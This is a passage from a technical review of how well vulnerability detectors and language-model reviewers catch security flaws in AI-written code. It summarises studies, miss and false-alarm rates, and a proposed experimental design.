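The closest later test uses a detector to choose among several suggestions. *SecCodePRM* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026) describes a process reward model, which scores each step of a piece of code as a language model writes it. A step is roughly the lines between two blank lines. The training data came from existing vulnerability datasets, such as SVEN and the paired functions in PrimeVul, so it is largely human-written code. The researchers left out Big-Vul and PrimeVul's unpaired functions because the vulnerable functions were up to three times as long as the safe ones, and a model could have learned to judge by length.

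The score r_i of step i is the estimated probability that the step is safe minus the probability that it is vulnerable. A weighted average gives the score of the whole program:

R = Σ w_i · r_i, where w_i = exp(−r_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / τ)

Risky steps get more weight, and a smaller τ increases that weight. For example, if three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and −0.5, their ordinary average is 0.43. With τ = 0.5, the one risky step lowers the program's score to −0.35, which makes the program look unsafe.

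Yu and colleagues had two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder write 10 or 20 candidates for each task and used the detector to rank them. In one benchmark, which used CodeQL to check security, about 75% of randomly chosen valid programs were secure, and the detector's top choices were secure significantly more often. When five choices counted instead of one, a general-purpose ranking model without security training did slightly better than the detector.

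The other benchmark, CWEval, runs tests for both functionality and security, so its results don't depend on CodeQL. The share of top choices that worked rose by 11.09%, and the share that both worked and were secure rose by 12.98%. If these are percentage points, the share that worked but were insecure fell by only about 2 points. Most of the improvement seems to have come from choosing code that works.

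We can't work out a detector's miss rate from how well it ranks programs, even if the ranking is perfect. Suppose a detector gives an insecure program a 40% probability of being vulnerable and a secure one 10%. It ranks them correctly, but a screen that flags only programs above 50% would miss the insecure one. If the detector's scores were all lower by the same amount on AI-written code, it would rank programs just as well but miss more of the insecure ones.

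Yu and colleagues' results also leave it unclear how well their detector does on human-written code. On PrimeVul's pairs, it missed about 6% of the flaws and raised no false alarms, far better than the other models they list. On PreciseBugs, which contains much longer code, it missed 33% of the flaws, and only 53% of its warnings were correct. Because these miss rates are so far apart, it would be hard to choose one to compare with a miss rate on AI-written code.

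### The just-in-time pipeline

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) presents a "just-in-time vulnerability detection and remediation pipeline" that uses CodeQL, the Python analyser Bandit, and a Claude model prompted to review code. The pipeline doesn't contain a trained vulnerability detector.

In each run, a Claude model writes Python code for 26 prompts that cover nine types of weakness. The two analysers scan the code while the same Claude model, in a separate role, reviews it. The pipeline adds background to the reviewer's findings, including known attack techniques and examples of similar flaws, and sends everything back to the model for a repair. In one configuration, the model also receives the analysers' warnings. CodeQL and Bandit then scan the repaired code. Surikov ran both configurations ten times with each of four models. The table gives the average number of warnings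 per program:

| Model | Before repair | After repair, reviewer's findings only | After repair, with analysers' warnings too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 1.04 | 0.62 |
| Sonnet 5 | 1.44 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

Warnings fell by an average of 42% when the model was given only the reviewer's findings, and by 57% when it was also given the analysers' warnings. But the same analysers later scored the repairs, so the extra reduction shows that a model can remove a known warning, not that the repaired code has fewer of the flaws that CodeQL and Bandit can't find. Surikov notes that a clean scan doesn't confirm security. He also notes that he didn't test whether the repaired programs still work, so a repair could score well by removing part of the program.

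Between 15% and 22% of repairs introduced a new type of warning, so an automatic repair tool should at least rescan the code after a repair. Surikov doesn't compare the reviewer's findings with independently confirmed flaws, so we can't tell how many flaws the reviewer missed.

Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, used much better ground truth. They collected 63,684 programs that 12 models had written for 899 tasks with executable security tests. Their method prompts a language model, and they compared it with static analysers, a language model acting as a judge, and the uncertainty of the model that wrote the code. They didn't test a detector trained on known flaws. The static analysers reported the right type of weakness in 15% of the insecure programs but also in 12% of the secure ones, so their performance was close to chance.

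### The state of the question in September 2026

Farhad and Dass list as an open question whether LineVul, LLMxCPG and VulBERTa, another language model trained to detect flaws, lose accuracy on AI-written code. They suggest testing this with LLMVul, whose newest functions date from September 2026. Lu and Lagaisse tested LineVul and VulBERTa in 2025, but not on a collection of AI-written code.

The PrimeVul study, which Farhad and Dass cite as evidence of a problem, also doesn't show whether detectors trained on human-written code work on AI-written code. Ding and colleagues used language models such as StarCoder2 and GPT-4 to classify functions, not to write them.

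Farhad and Dass propose to measure the loss of accuracy by the fall in F1, but F1 could fall simply because only 8% of LLMVul's labelled functions are vulnerable, compared with about 46% of Devign's samples. A detector that misses 20% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 5% of the others on both datasets would have an F1 of 86% on Devign and 68% on LLMVul.

No published study seems to have run VulDeePecker, SySeVR or any other slice-based detector on AI-written code. Chan and colleagues retrained DeepDevVuln on the slices from VulDeePecker and SySeVR, and it missed only 3% to 4% of the vulnerable ones. But these slices were the original human-written and synthetic samples, and they didn't use the retrained versions to filter the AI-written completions.

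### An experiment that would settle it

The experiment should start by giving people and models the same programming tasks. Rahman and colleagues found that the task explains 57% of the variance in whether a working program is insecure, while the choice of model explains only 6%. Tasks probably affect the type and form of the flaws too. If the human-written flaws came from an operating system and the AI-written ones from small web servers, a difference in miss rates could have little to do with who wrote the code.

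Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) set a precedent for matching human-written and AI-written code in C and C++. In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, they gave Copilot the code that came before known human-written flaws. Copilot reproduced the flaw about 33% of the time and the later fix about 25% of the time. This method produces both kinds of code for the same place in a real project, but exact copies of the human flaw can't reveal a difference in form, and much of a slice would still be the original developer's code. A better test would also have people and models write code from scratch to the same written specification. The human participants would have to work without an assistant, or the researchers could use human solutions from before mid-2021. None of the tasks or their solutions should appear in the detector's training data.

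Ground-truth labels should come from successful attacks, which prove that a flaw exists, or from sanitizer reports on actual runs, not from a static analyser. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* describes BaxBench, a benchmark that has models write complete server applications and then attacks the ones that work. The attacks succeed against about half of these working applications. A failed attack doesn't prove that the code is safe, so reviewers who know neither the author nor the detector's verdict should check a random sample of the code that survives.

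When there is too much code to check completely, researchers can check random samples of what the detector flagged and what it passed. If it flagged F functions and passed P, and the reviewers find that shares r_F and r_P of these are vulnerable, the estimated miss rate is

P · r_P / (P · r_P + F · r_F).

Suppose a detector flags 600 of 10,000 functions, and 60% of those are vulnerable. Reviewers check 500 of the 9,400 functions it passed and find that 10 of them, or 2%, are vulnerable. By this estimate, the detector caught 360 vulnerable functions and missed 188, a miss rate of 34%. The estimate depends on only 10 vulnerable functions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 49%. This method would also make LLMVul more useful, since the method doesn't depend on the dataset's own labels.

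**Thresholds.** Researchers should set the threshold on safe human-written code, apply it unchanged to AI-written code, and report the miss rate and false alarm rate for each. These are the rates a team would get if it kept using its existing screen. Researchers should then adjust the threshold for AI-written code until its false alarm rate matches the rate for human-written code. If the difference in miss rates disappears, AI-written code only shifts the detector's scores, which a team can easily correct by changing the threshold. If the difference remains, the detector is worse at distinguishing flawed from safe code when the code is AI-written. The false alarm limit of 0.5% that Ding and colleagues used allows only five false alarms in 1,000 safe samples, so a small experiment would need a higher limit, such as 5%.

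Researchers need complete programs to test VulDeePecker and SySeVR. For each confirmed flaw, they should record whether any gadget (a slice of the program) contains it, whether truncation removed something essential, and how the network classified what was left. These records separate flaws that never reached the network from those it misclassified. The detector catches a flaw if it flags at least one gadget that contains the flawed statement.

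The researchers should also repair each flaw with as small a change as possible and run the detector again. If the detector still flags the repaired code, it probably wasn't responding to the flaw.

Researchers should report a separate miss rate for each kind of flaw and fix the categories before they see any results. Overflows at library calls, overflows in hand-written loops and missing checks belong in separate categories because slice-based detectors handle them very differently.

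The main practical obstacle is finding enough flaws, since the experiment needs roughly 200 independent ones of each kind from each source. Running the same task many times doesn't help much, because a model's programs for the same task tend to be similar. Rahman and colleagues found that when a working program was insecure, all the model's other samples for that task were also insecure in 86% of cases. With one working program for each of their 899 tasks, a model like Claude Opus 5, with an insecurity rate of 6%, would produce about 54 flaws of all kinds combined. The open-weight models they tested, with rates of 24% to 60%, would produce about 216 to 539. An experiment on the best current models would therefore need many more tasks or have to focus on one or two kinds of flaw.

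The FormAI-v2 dataset by Tihanyi and colleagues contains far more code, and all of it compiles, so a slicer could process most of it. But it has no human-written solutions to the same tasks, and its labels would need checking.

A smaller test is possible with existing data. VulBench-CPP, the contest benchmark by Mahmud and colleagues, has human-written and AI-written C++ solutions to the same tasks, and sanitizers confirmed errors in about 600 of the AI-written ones. Running SySeVR and LineVul on these would measure their miss rates on AI-written code to within about 4 percentage points, if we ignore the similarity between solutions to the same task. VulDeePecker would probably do badly, because about half of the sanitizer findings are integer overflows, and many of those may involve no library call. The comparison with human-written code would be much less precise, because sanitizers confirmed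 errors in only 43 human-written programs, giving a margin of error of up to 15 points for the miss rate on those programs.

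## Ways to lower the misses

The simplest way to miss fewer flaws is to lower the detector's threshold so that it flags more code. Any other remedy is worthwhile only if it catches more flaws than a lower threshold would at the same false alarm rate. Published results often give accuracy or F1 instead of the miss and false alarm rates, but readers can usually work out both rates from the published figures.

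### Lowering the threshold

Suppose a missed flaw costs C_m and a false alarm costs C_f. Flagging a function that has probability p of being vulnerable is worthwhile if p · C_m is greater than (1 − p) · C_f, or

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. This assumes that the scores are real probabilities, so that about one in 20 functions with a score of 5% is vulnerable. That may not be true for AI-written code, even if it is for human-written code.

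How much a lower threshold helps depends on why the misses went up. As an illustration, let the scores of safe functions follow a bell curve around 0 and those of vulnerable functions a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The detector flags scores above 1.645. The last two columns show what happens if the team lowers the threshold until the miss rate is back at 36%:

| Code | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Miss rate, lower threshold | False alarm rate, lower threshold |
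|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 36% | 5% | – | – |
| AI-written, all scores 0.5 lower | 56% | 2% | 36% | 5% |
| AI-written, only vulnerable code scores lower (by 1) | 74% | 5% | 36% | 26% |

A new threshold fixes the problem completely in the second row. In the third, it recovers missed flaws, but each one brings many more false alarms.

### Sending unfamiliar code to other checks

A team could also keep its threshold and send code that lies far from the training data to a slower check, such as a human reviewer. But Ievtushenko and colleagues found that distance predicts mistakes only weakly. By their figures, the farthest tenth of the code contains roughly 12% of CodeBERT's misses, hardly more than the 10% expected in a random tenth.

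The method is least useful for flaws in fluent, conventional code. The earlier `strncpy` fragment differs from a common safe version by only two tokens, so the distance between their vectors is close to zero and the function gets no extra check. Its similarity to safe code also lowers the detector's own score, so both the distance score and the detector miss the flaw.

Measuring how far code is from the detector's training data may still help a team spot projects with unusual macros and conventions. The team should trust the detector less on that code, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

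### SecureFalcon and its test set

When flaws take a different form in AI-written code, the most direct response is to retrain the detector on such code. In *SecureFalcon*, Ferrag, Battah and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on FormAI, the collection of C programs that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote and the model checker ESBMC labelled. In their test, the language model missed 483 of 15,533 vulnerable samples (3.1%) and flagged 740 of 4,528 safe ones (16.3%).

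The low miss rate may be mostly due to duplicates. FormAI has 57,389 unique vulnerable programs, but SecureFalcon's training and test sets together have 70,907 vulnerable samples. If each sample is a whole program and neither set repeats a program, at least 13,518 of the vulnerable test samples (87%) are also in the training set. The safe samples don't outnumber the unique safe programs, which might explain why the detector did so much worse on them.

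The task was also easy. The most common label in the data is "buffer overflow on scanf", so a detector could do well by flagging calls to `scanf`, including the harmless ones that ESBMC reports. A random forest, a much simpler classifier, reached 91% accuracy, compared with SecureFalcon's 94%.

Ferrag and colleagues also tested SecureFalcon on a larger collection of mostly human-written code, which includes Big-Vul, Juliet and the data from SySeVR and ReVeal. Based on the published precision and recall, SecureFalcon missed about 31% of the vulnerable samples and flagged about 3% of the safe ones. In both tests, the training code came from the same sources as the test code.

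### VulnScout-C: two checks on every generated program

Lassoued, Mbarek and colleagues (2026), in *VulnScout-C*, filtered their AI-written training code more strictly. Their pipeline works like this:

1. A language-model agent receives a CWE number and a request for either vulnerable or safe code, and plans a C program. In some rounds it also gets two existing examples.
2. A second agent writes the program, and a compiler checks that it builds.
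3. ESBMC searches the program for errors for up to 30 seconds, following each loop for at most eight iterations.
4. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reviews the program without access to ESBMC's result.
5. The pipeline keeps the program only if both checks agree with the requested label.

Of 52,714 programs, 33,565 passed both checks, but ESBMC and GPT-OSS-120B may have agreed for different reasons. ESBMC can't detect SQL injection, yet the dataset has 759 vulnerable samples of that type, and ESBMC must have reported a violation in each of them. Presumably it found some other error, such as an unchecked null pointer. GPT-OSS-120B received the intended label along with the code, which could have made it more likely to agree with that label.

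The researchers trained the detector, VulnScout-C, on these programs as well as Juliet, FormAI-v2, BenchVul and a set of real-world functions. They tested it on CASTLE, a benchmark of 250 small, human-written C programs, 150 of them vulnerable. It missed 21 flaws (14%) and flagged 23 of the 100 safe programs. With so few samples, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 21%. It is also likely to be higher than 14%, because the researchers used the CASTLE score to choose which version of the detector to keep from the last training stage.

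Lassoued and colleagues credit much of the performance to the new AI-written data. Accuracy on CASTLE was 28.0% without it and 79.6% with it. The 28.0% is suspiciously low, because flagging every program would give 60%. Together with the published F1, it implies that the detector missed about 70% of the flaws and flagged about 74% of the safe programs. Reversing every answer would have given 72% accuracy. A lack of AI-written data could reduce a detector to guessing, but it wouldn't normally make it this much worse. Something else was probably wrong, so the comparison is poor evidence that the AI-written data helped.

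The same data also didn't help every model. CodeBERT, trained on it, missed nothing on CASTLE but produced 241 false warnings.

### TitanVul: generated examples for rare flaws

Li, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, started from real code. With the help of language models, they selected 38,863 vulnerable functions and their fixes from seven public datasets to form a training set, TitanVul. Their test set, BenchVul, has 50 vulnerable functions and 50 fixed versions for each of the 25 CWE types MITRE ranks as most dangerous.

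Some of these types are so rare in the public data that the researchers generated examples with four language-model agents. The first agent invents an application and a way to attack it, and the second writes a function with a matching flaw. The third looks for the flaw and repairs it, and the fourth compares the two versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated the examples, and GPT-4o checked each pair. For BenchVul, a researcher also reviewed every pair. Seven others judged a random sample of 275 pairs and found 253 (92%) correct.

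The researchers trained UniXcoder, a language model for code, with and without 100 generated examples of each vulnerability type. The generated examples raised its accuracy on BenchVul from 0.767 to 0.874. Judging by the published F1 scores, the miss rate fell from roughly 29% to 11% and the false alarm rate from roughly 17% to 14%. Changing the threshold can't lower both rates at once, so the model itself got better at this test.

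It is less clear whether the detector got better at finding flaws in general, because the same pipeline produced the added training examples and part of the test. The public datasets have only 21 examples of hard-coded credentials, so at least 29 of the 50 in BenchVul must be generated. Accuracy on this type rose from 0.60 to 0.83, one of the gains the researchers highlight.

The repairing agent also adds comments that describe the original flaw and explain the fix. If those comments stay in the data, a model can recognise a fixed function without analysing its code.

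A detector can be more accurate and still miss more flaws, as TitanVul's results without generated examples show. On the C and C++ part of BenchVul, UniXcoder was most accurate after training on TitanVul, but it missed 44% of the flaws at a false alarm rate of about 10%. After training on PrimeVul, it was slightly less accurate but missed only 18%, at a false alarm rate of about 40%. Li and colleagues rank TitanVul first, but a team that mainly cares about misses would have to compare the two training sets at the same false alarm rate.

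*TitanCA* (2026) describes a larger dataset of more than 342,000 likely vulnerable samples, again from both real disclosures and generated code.

### Unseen models and human-written code

None of these tests uses code from an AI model that is absent from the training data. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote both the training and the test code for SecureFalcon, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the generated examples in both the training and the test data for the BenchVul experiment. People wrote the code in CASTLE. This is a serious gap because companies replace the models behind their assistants every few months, so a detector will often have to screen code from a model newer than its training data. FormAI-v2 has programs from nine models, so researchers could train on eight and test on the ninth, though the labels would again come from ESBMC.

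Nothing so far suggests that training on AI-written code makes detectors worse on human-written code, but the evidence is limited. VulnScout-C did fairly well on CASTLE's hand-made programs. In BenchVul, the generated examples improved results for nearly all CWE types, including some with many real examples. Neither result isolates how AI-written training data affects performance on real, human-written functions. Improta and colleagues found that simple language models trained only on AI-written code predicted human-written code poorly, so adding AI-written examples seems safer than replacing human-written ones with them. A team that retrains its detector should test the old and new versions on the same flaws in human-written code, at the same false alarm rate.

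### Language models as reviewers

General-purpose language models can review code without any training on labelled flaws. Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025), in *Secure Coding with AI*, tested them on code from real ChatGPT conversations. Four static analysers scanned 2,315 snippets in C, C++ and C#, and manual review confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files. The models then reviewed these files:

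| Model | Detected | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46 of 56 | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 44 of 56 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 45 of 56 | 20% |

The differences between the models are too small to mean anything. In a similar test a year earlier, GPT-4o detected 18 of 32 flaws, a miss rate of 44%.

The miss rate for AI-written code in general is probably higher than these figures. The test included only flaws that a static analyser had already flagged, which tend to be conspicuous. Users rather than ChatGPT had supplied the code for 25 of the 56 flaws. The models reviewed files with confirmed flaws, so we learn little about false alarms on clean code.

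Finding flaws in a whole project is harder. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 265 known vulnerabilities of eight types from real C, C++ and Java projects. After first publishing the study in January 2026, they added two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both agents could search each project freely but had no internet access.

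| Tool | Miss rate, C and C++ (110 flaws) | Miss rate, Java (155 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 40% | 36% |
| Claude Code | 41% | 18% |
| CodeQL | 86% | 86% |

The agents did far better than CodeQL, although the flaws are public and the models may have been trained on some of the fixes. Results also depend heavily on how a tool uses its model. With GPT-5.4, Codex found 66 of the 110 C and C++ flaws, while RepoAudit, a specialised detector with a fixed sequence of prompts, found 2.

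Many of the misses occurred because the agents didn't recognize a project's functions for allocating or releasing memory. In one Linux file of more than 17,000 lines, both agents overlooked a memory leak because they hadn't identified `nlmsg_new` as a function that allocates memory. After the researchers gave the agents a list of each project's allocation and release functions, Codex's miss rate on memory leaks fell from 32% to 10%, and Claude Code's fell from 20% to 4%. Writing such a list takes much less work than retraining a detector.

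To study false alarms, Li and colleagues ran the tools on 24 projects and modules under active development. Codex produced 44 warnings, about 20% of them false, and Claude Code produced 131, about 79% of them false. However, Codex also judged which warnings were correct, including its own. People checked 621 of these judgments, covering warnings from all the tools, and found about 94% of them right. If many of the roughly 35 errors concerned Codex's own warnings, its record would look considerably worse.

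### Reading a model's internal activations

Agents like these can take minutes per function, which is too slow for a screen in an editor. Lbath and Amini (2026), in *REVA*, present a detector called Reva that gives a function to a language model and takes the model's internal activations, the vectors it computes for each token, instead of asking for an answer. Reva then feeds these activations to a small classifier called a probe.

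The prompt contains the function, Semgrep's warnings, related code from the project and a description of likely attacks that other agents prepared in advance. The model processes this prompt once and generates no text. Reva collects the vectors of the function's own tokens at four layers in the middle and later parts of the network. The probe then weights the tokens and combines them. In simplified form, with a vector h_t for each token t, it calculates

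α_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_j exp(q · h_j)

score = w · Σ_t α_t h_t

Training adjusts the vectors q and w. q determines which tokens get the most weight, and w turns the weighted average into a risk score. The real probe uses eight sets of weights at once. Replacing the weighted average with a plain one lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, perhaps because only a few tokens carry evidence of the flaw.

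Lbath and Amini trained the probe on 3,789 pairs of vulnerable and safe functions from PrimeVul and tested it on 435 newer pairs. They compared it with VulTriage and VulAgent, two systems in which a language model reasons through several steps before it gives a verdict. The miss rates here follow from the published accuracies and false alarm rates:

| Language model | Detector | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Time per function |
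|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Reva | 40% | 40% | 1.3 seconds |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | VulTriage | 36% | 46% | 6 minutes |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | VulAgent | 75% | 20% | 58 minutes |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Reva | 41% | 41% | 0.9 seconds |
| Qwen3.8-27B | VulTriage | 17% | 75% | 9 minutes |
| Qwen3.8-27B | VulAgent | 59% | 32% | 94 minutes |

Reva is about as accurate as the best of the slow systems and takes a tiny fraction of the time. The same models were 7 to 9 points less accurate when asked for a direct verdict on the same prompt, so their activations contain information that doesn't reach the answer.

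All of these results are still weak in absolute terms. With miss and false alarm rates both at 40%, passing Reva lowers the odds that a function is vulnerable by only a third. The false alarm rate may be lower on ordinary code, since PrimeVul's pairs are an unusually hard test.

Reva's miss rate also equals its false alarm rate with every model. Since half of the test functions are vulnerable, this means Reva flagged exactly half of the functions each time, which suggests that the researchers set the threshold at the median test score. But a team screening new code wouldn't know what share of the functions is vulnerable.

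Reva reads existing, mostly human-written functions, so its results don't show whether a model's activations reveal flaws while it writes code. Lbath and Amini cite work by Sternfeld and colleagues and by Di Cicco in which probes predicted whether generated code would be insecure or incorrect. A company that runs its own assistant could add such a probe with little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. Outside customers normally can't, because they don't have access to the activations. A probe will also miss any flaw that leaves no trace in the activations.

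### When a model reviews its own code

Using one model to both write and review code is convenient, but the model may repeat its mistakes during review. A model that has learned an incorrect rule about buffer sizes could write an overflow and then accept it as correct. But many flaws may arise simply because the original request didn't mention security, and asking the same model for a security review removes that cause.

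The older evidence on models reviewing their own code is discouraging. Belozerov and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yu and colleagues (not the developers of SecCodePRM) in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often judged their own vulnerable programs to be secure and sometimes contradicted their earlier verdicts. In a test by Blain and Noiseux, models missed about a fifth of the proven flaws in their own code. Neither result shows that models review their own code less well than other models' code, because that would require comparing the two.

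The ChatGPT conversations allow a rough comparison between model families, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the AI-written code in them. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 belong to the same family as those models, unlike Claude Opus 4.1. Claude made 45 detections and the two GPT models made 46 and 44, so there is no visible disadvantage to using a detector from the same family as the model that wrote the code. But with only 31 flaws in AI-written code, the test could easily miss a moderate disadvantage.

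Models from different companies may also share blind spots. If two reviewers have miss rates m_1 and m_2 and their misses have correlation ρ, the share of flaws that both miss is

m_1 · m_2 + ρ · √(m_1(1 − m_1) · m_2(1 − m_2)).

In the project-scale study, Codex missed 38% of the flaws and Claude Code missed 28%. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 10% of the flaws. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, both would miss about 21%. Li, Jiang and colleagues found that the two agents detected many of the same flaws, though we would expect some overlap even from independent reviewers.

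Combining Reva's scores from two language models gave an accuracy of 60.7%, compared with 58.9% and 60.0% for each alone. If the errors were independent and the scores followed bell curves, the combination should reach about 63%, so the two versions seem to make many of the same errors. These shared errors may have little to do with the language models, since both probes learned from the same labels and some functions are hard to judge.

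None of these experiments measures whether the flaws a model writes are the ones it tends to miss. Researchers could test this by having two models review both their own and each other's flawed code. Suppose model A misses 30% of the flaws in its own code and 20% of those in B's, while B misses 25% of the flaws in its own code and 22% of those in A's. A's miss rate is then 8 points higher than B's on A's code, and B's is 5 points higher than A's on B's code, so on average a model misses 6.5 points more than the other when the code is its own. This pattern can't arise just because one model is the better reviewer or writes subtler flaws. The test would also need safe code, to check whether a model is simply more reluctant to flag its own work.

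### Combining a learned detector with other tools

Ferrag and colleagues recommend combining a learned detector with static analysers and ESBMC, but they don't measure the result. CASTLE allows an estimate, because Lassoued and colleagues list results for both VulnScout-C and ESBMC. ESBMC missed 97 of the 150 flaws and seems to have flagged 9 of the 100 safe programs. If the two tools make their errors independently, the combinations would perform as follows:

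| Screen | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| VulnScout-C alone | 14% | 23% |
| ESBMC alone | 65% | 9% |
| Flag if either tool does | 9% | 30% |
| Flag only if both tools do | 70% | 2% |

Using ESBMC to confirm the detector's warnings would almost eliminate false alarms but miss most flaws. To lower misses, a team has to flag code if either tool does. CBMC, another bounded model checker, found only 18 of the flaws but raised no false alarms. Adding it instead of ESBMC would lower the miss rate to about 12% without raising the false alarm rate.

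However, the errors may not be independent. VulnScout-C was trained partly on code that ESBMC had labelled or approved, so the two could well miss the same flaws. In the worst case, the combined miss rate would stay at 14%. Combining tools that work in different ways is more promising. For example, when Mahmud and colleagues tested contest programs, sanitizers and ESBMC mostly flagged different ones.

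A team can save time by running the slow tool only on code that the detector passes, since flagged code will get attention anyway. This catches the same flaws as running both tools on everything. On CASTLE, ESBMC would check only 98 of the 250 programs. The saving is smaller in ordinary projects, where most code is safe and passes the detector. Model checking can also be slow even on short programs. Ferrag and colleagues describe one with two nested loops on which ESBMC took more than seven hours to find an integer overflow. A screen therefore needs a time limit, and it should report code that reaches the limit as unchecked, not safe.

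Sanitizers add few false alarms, and they can catch flaws that a slice-based detector never receives as input. For example, a sanitizer would report the overflow in the copy loop of the earlier `save_user` function as soon as a test used a nine-digit code. The unchecked `malloc` in the same function is harder to catch this way, because a test would have to make the allocation fail.

Sanitizers and model checkers can't help find a missing permission check unless somebody specifies who is allowed to do what. A team can write tests that attempt forbidden actions, such as opening another customer's invoice, and run them on every change, whether a person or an AI wrote it.
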